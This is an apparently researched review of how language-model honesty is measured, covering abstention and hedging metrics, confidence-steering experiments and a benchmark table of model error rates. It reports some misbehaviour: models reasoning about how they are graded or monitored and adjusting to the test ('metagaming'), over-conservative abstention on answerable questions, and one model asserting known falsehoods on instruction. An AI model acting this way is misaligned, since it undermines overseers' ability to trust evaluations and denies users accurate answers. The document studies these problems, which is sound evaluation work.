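*Alignment for Honesty* counts any reply with a phrase such as "I'm not familiar with" as an abstention when calculating prudence. For accuracy, it counts a reply as right if it contains the correct answer. "I'm not familiar with its history, but I think the University of Tartu opened in 1632" is therefore both an abstention and a right answer. If the model answered "1632" before training, the new reply counts as over-conservative, although the reader still gets the year and a fair warning. If the new reply said 1802 instead, it could count as prudent despite giving the wrong year. The team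 saw few replies that combined such a phrase with an answer, but a policy trained to hedge would write many, so a tester should count hedged answers separately from abstentions.

The hedge rate alone is weak evidence of whether a model has become more honest. Suppose a policy gets 60 of 100 questions right and hedges 30 answers both before and after training. Before training, 18 of the hedged answers are right, so hedged and plain answers are equally accurate, at 60%. After training, only 5 of the hedged answers are right, so hedged answers are 17% accurate and plain ones 79%. The hedge rate hasn't changed, but the hedges are now much more useful for identifying wrong answers.

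Testers also have to decide what counts as a hedge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Astra, the company's flagship model, is less likely than earlier models to add excessive or judgmental caveats to harmless requests. A caveat about whether a request is wise doesn't express doubt about a fact, so testers who simply count cautious phrases could mistake an improvement in tone for overconfidence.

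### Unfamiliar questions and unfamiliar prompts

*Alignment for Honesty* also introduced two sets of 1,000 questions to test whether caution carried over to new material. One asked about scientific papers from 2023, which the model could not have learned about, and the other contained questions it could almost certainly answer. The policy trained with confidence phrases did well on both, declining 80% of the first set and 4% of the second. The policy trained only to answer known questions and decline unknown ones declined just 34% of the first set.

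A pair of extreme sets like this can still make a policy look more honest than it is. If only the unknown set asks about scientific papers, a policy that declines every question about a paper passes both tests without recognising what it knows. Such a shortcut is harder to use on questions of ordinary difficulty. For the method that used all ten samples, over-conservativeness was 24% on a set of unambiguous questions from Natural Questions, compared with 16% on TriviaQA.

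The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the subject. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, told models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold. Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, abstained on less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. They had another model rephrase the prompt in 20 ways without changing its meaning. At a threshold of 100%, 13 of the 20 versions made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of the questions. An abstention rate measured with a single prompt may therefore reflect the prompt's wording more than the model's behavior.

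A capable model may also adjust its behaviour to the test. OpenAI calls a model's reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored "metagaming", and warns that such awareness limits what OpenAI's own alignment tests can show. If a model works out that a quiz has no penalty for errors, it could reasonably guess throughout, and the tester would learn little about how it answers users.

### Does the model act on its stated confidence?

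A model can state well-calibrated confidence and still ignore it when deciding whether to answer. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models use their confidence for this decision. They turned 1,000 short factual questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and recorded two kinds of confidence. The first came from the probabilities the model gave to the four options, rescaled to fit its accuracy. The second was stated confidence, for which a separate prompt showed the model its own answer and asked it to rate its chance of being right on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They later asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

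GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted whether it would abstain in the second. A 10-percentage-point increase in its probability-based confidence made abstention about 12 points less likely. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant documents did.

But GPT-4o didn't use its confidence well when deciding whether to abstain. It got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer all of them. When it could abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined 56.6%. Random abstention at that rate would have left 27.6% right, so its choices were only slightly better than chance. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, GPT-4o scored 27 per 100 questions when it answered everything and 17 when it could abstain. Yet the confidence based on its probabilities separated right answers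 from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. The prompt may partly explain this, because it warned that some questions might have no correct option when all of them did.

To test for cause and effect, the researchers changed Gemma's internal activations. From the questions Gemma had answered correctly, they took 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which that preference was weak. The average difference in activations between the two sets gave them a direction, which they added or subtracted while Gemma processed new questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions without this change, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the push towards low confidence and 53.7% with the push towards high confidence.

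The experiment shows that a signal inside the model controls abstention, but the signal may not represent confidence alone. The researchers chose the two groups of questions by comparing the model's confidence in its best answer with its confidence in abstaining. The signal therefore probably includes a preference for abstaining, and strengthening that preference would raise the abstention rate regardless of how likely the model thinks it is to be right. The small change in accuracy fits this interpretation, because accuracy should have risen more if strengthening the signal had made Gemma better at recognising its mistakes.

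Stated confidence was worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it still helped predict abstention in all four models after the researchers accounted for the probabilities. The two measures correlated only weakly, at about 0.3 to 0.4. So a model's stated confidence does reflect something that affects its decisions, including some mistaken doubts. The finding applies only to models that abstain reasonably often. The researchers left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

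The experiments used ready-made models and didn't compare versions from before and after confidence training. Rewarding only the stated confidence, as Rewarding Doubt does, could in principle make that number more accurate without changing when the model chooses to answer. A developer can check by repeating both rounds after training, the one where the model must answer and the one where it may decline, to see whether the model still withholds the answers that had the lowest stated confidence.

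Models also don't follow a stated threshold exactly. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%, although it should have answered. A user who asks for answers that are more likely right than wrong would lose many answers that meet that standard.

### Error and abstention rates of current models

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a benchmark of factual questions run by the firm Artificial Analysis. Accuracy doesn't penalise wrong guesses, so the benchmark's main score adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and counts an abstention as zero. The scale runs from −100 to 100, and models A and B would score 20 and 40.

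Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of all replies that weren't right. It would be 100% for model A and 33% for model B. This rate can mislead too. A model with 20 wrong answers out of 100 has a rate of 67% if it gets 70 right, but only 25% if it gets 20 right. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model can achieve that by declining almost every question it can't answer, even if it can answer very few.

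The number of wrong answers can be calculated from the published figures as accuracy minus the net score. The table uses figures Artificial Analysis published in April 2026, the September figures, and those from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October. For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the accuracy at the listed setting wasn't among the top three, so the third-highest accuracy is an upper limit. The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon are calculated from its net score and its hallucination rate of 11%. All the figures may be off by a point or so because of rounding.

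| Model and setting | Edition | Net score | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | April | 20 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | September | 44 | at most 65% | at most 21% | at least 14% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | September | 43 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | October, v1.1 | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | October, v1.1 | 48 | at most 66% | at most 18% | at least 16% |
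| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | October, v1.1 | 54 | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% |

Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon resemble models A and B. Fable has the highest accuracy in the October edition, but it gives about 17 more wrong answers per 100 questions than Carbon and only about nine more right ones. Fable leads if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.5 points, and Carbon leads if it is higher. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in April but came third on the net score, because it answered nearly everything and was wrong on more than a third of the questions.

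These figures don't show how well the models choose when to abstain. If Carbon had answered the questions it declined, it might have got most of them wrong, or half of them right. We would need its best guesses on those questions to know. Scores from different editions aren't directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. The Claude entries carry the label "Default Fallback", and an earlier entry named Opus 4.8 as the fallback, so a second model may have contributed some answers. However, models did no better on the published questions than on the secret ones, which suggests that they hadn't simply memorised the test.

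Developers' reports show similar trade-offs. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions when it has no documents to consult. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to assert something it knows to be false when it judges the harm to be low. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on the earlier Mythos Preview, says that model answered 12.1% of deliberately hard questions in 12 languages incorrectly and answered "Unsure" to 55.2%. The summary calls this well calibrated, but error and abstention rates can't show that without the model's stated confidence or best guesses.

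The cause of these scores is also unclear. The training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* states that OpenAI's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning, but not what reward they received for a right answer, a wrong one or an abstention. Artificial Analysis tests finished models, so its scores don't show which rewards were used to train Claude Opus 5.5 or any other model in the table. A higher net score could come from a penalty for errors, a reward for calibrated confidence, a larger model or better training text. Nobody outside the companies can credit the improvement to a particular method without knowing the rewards and comparing the model with a version trained without them.
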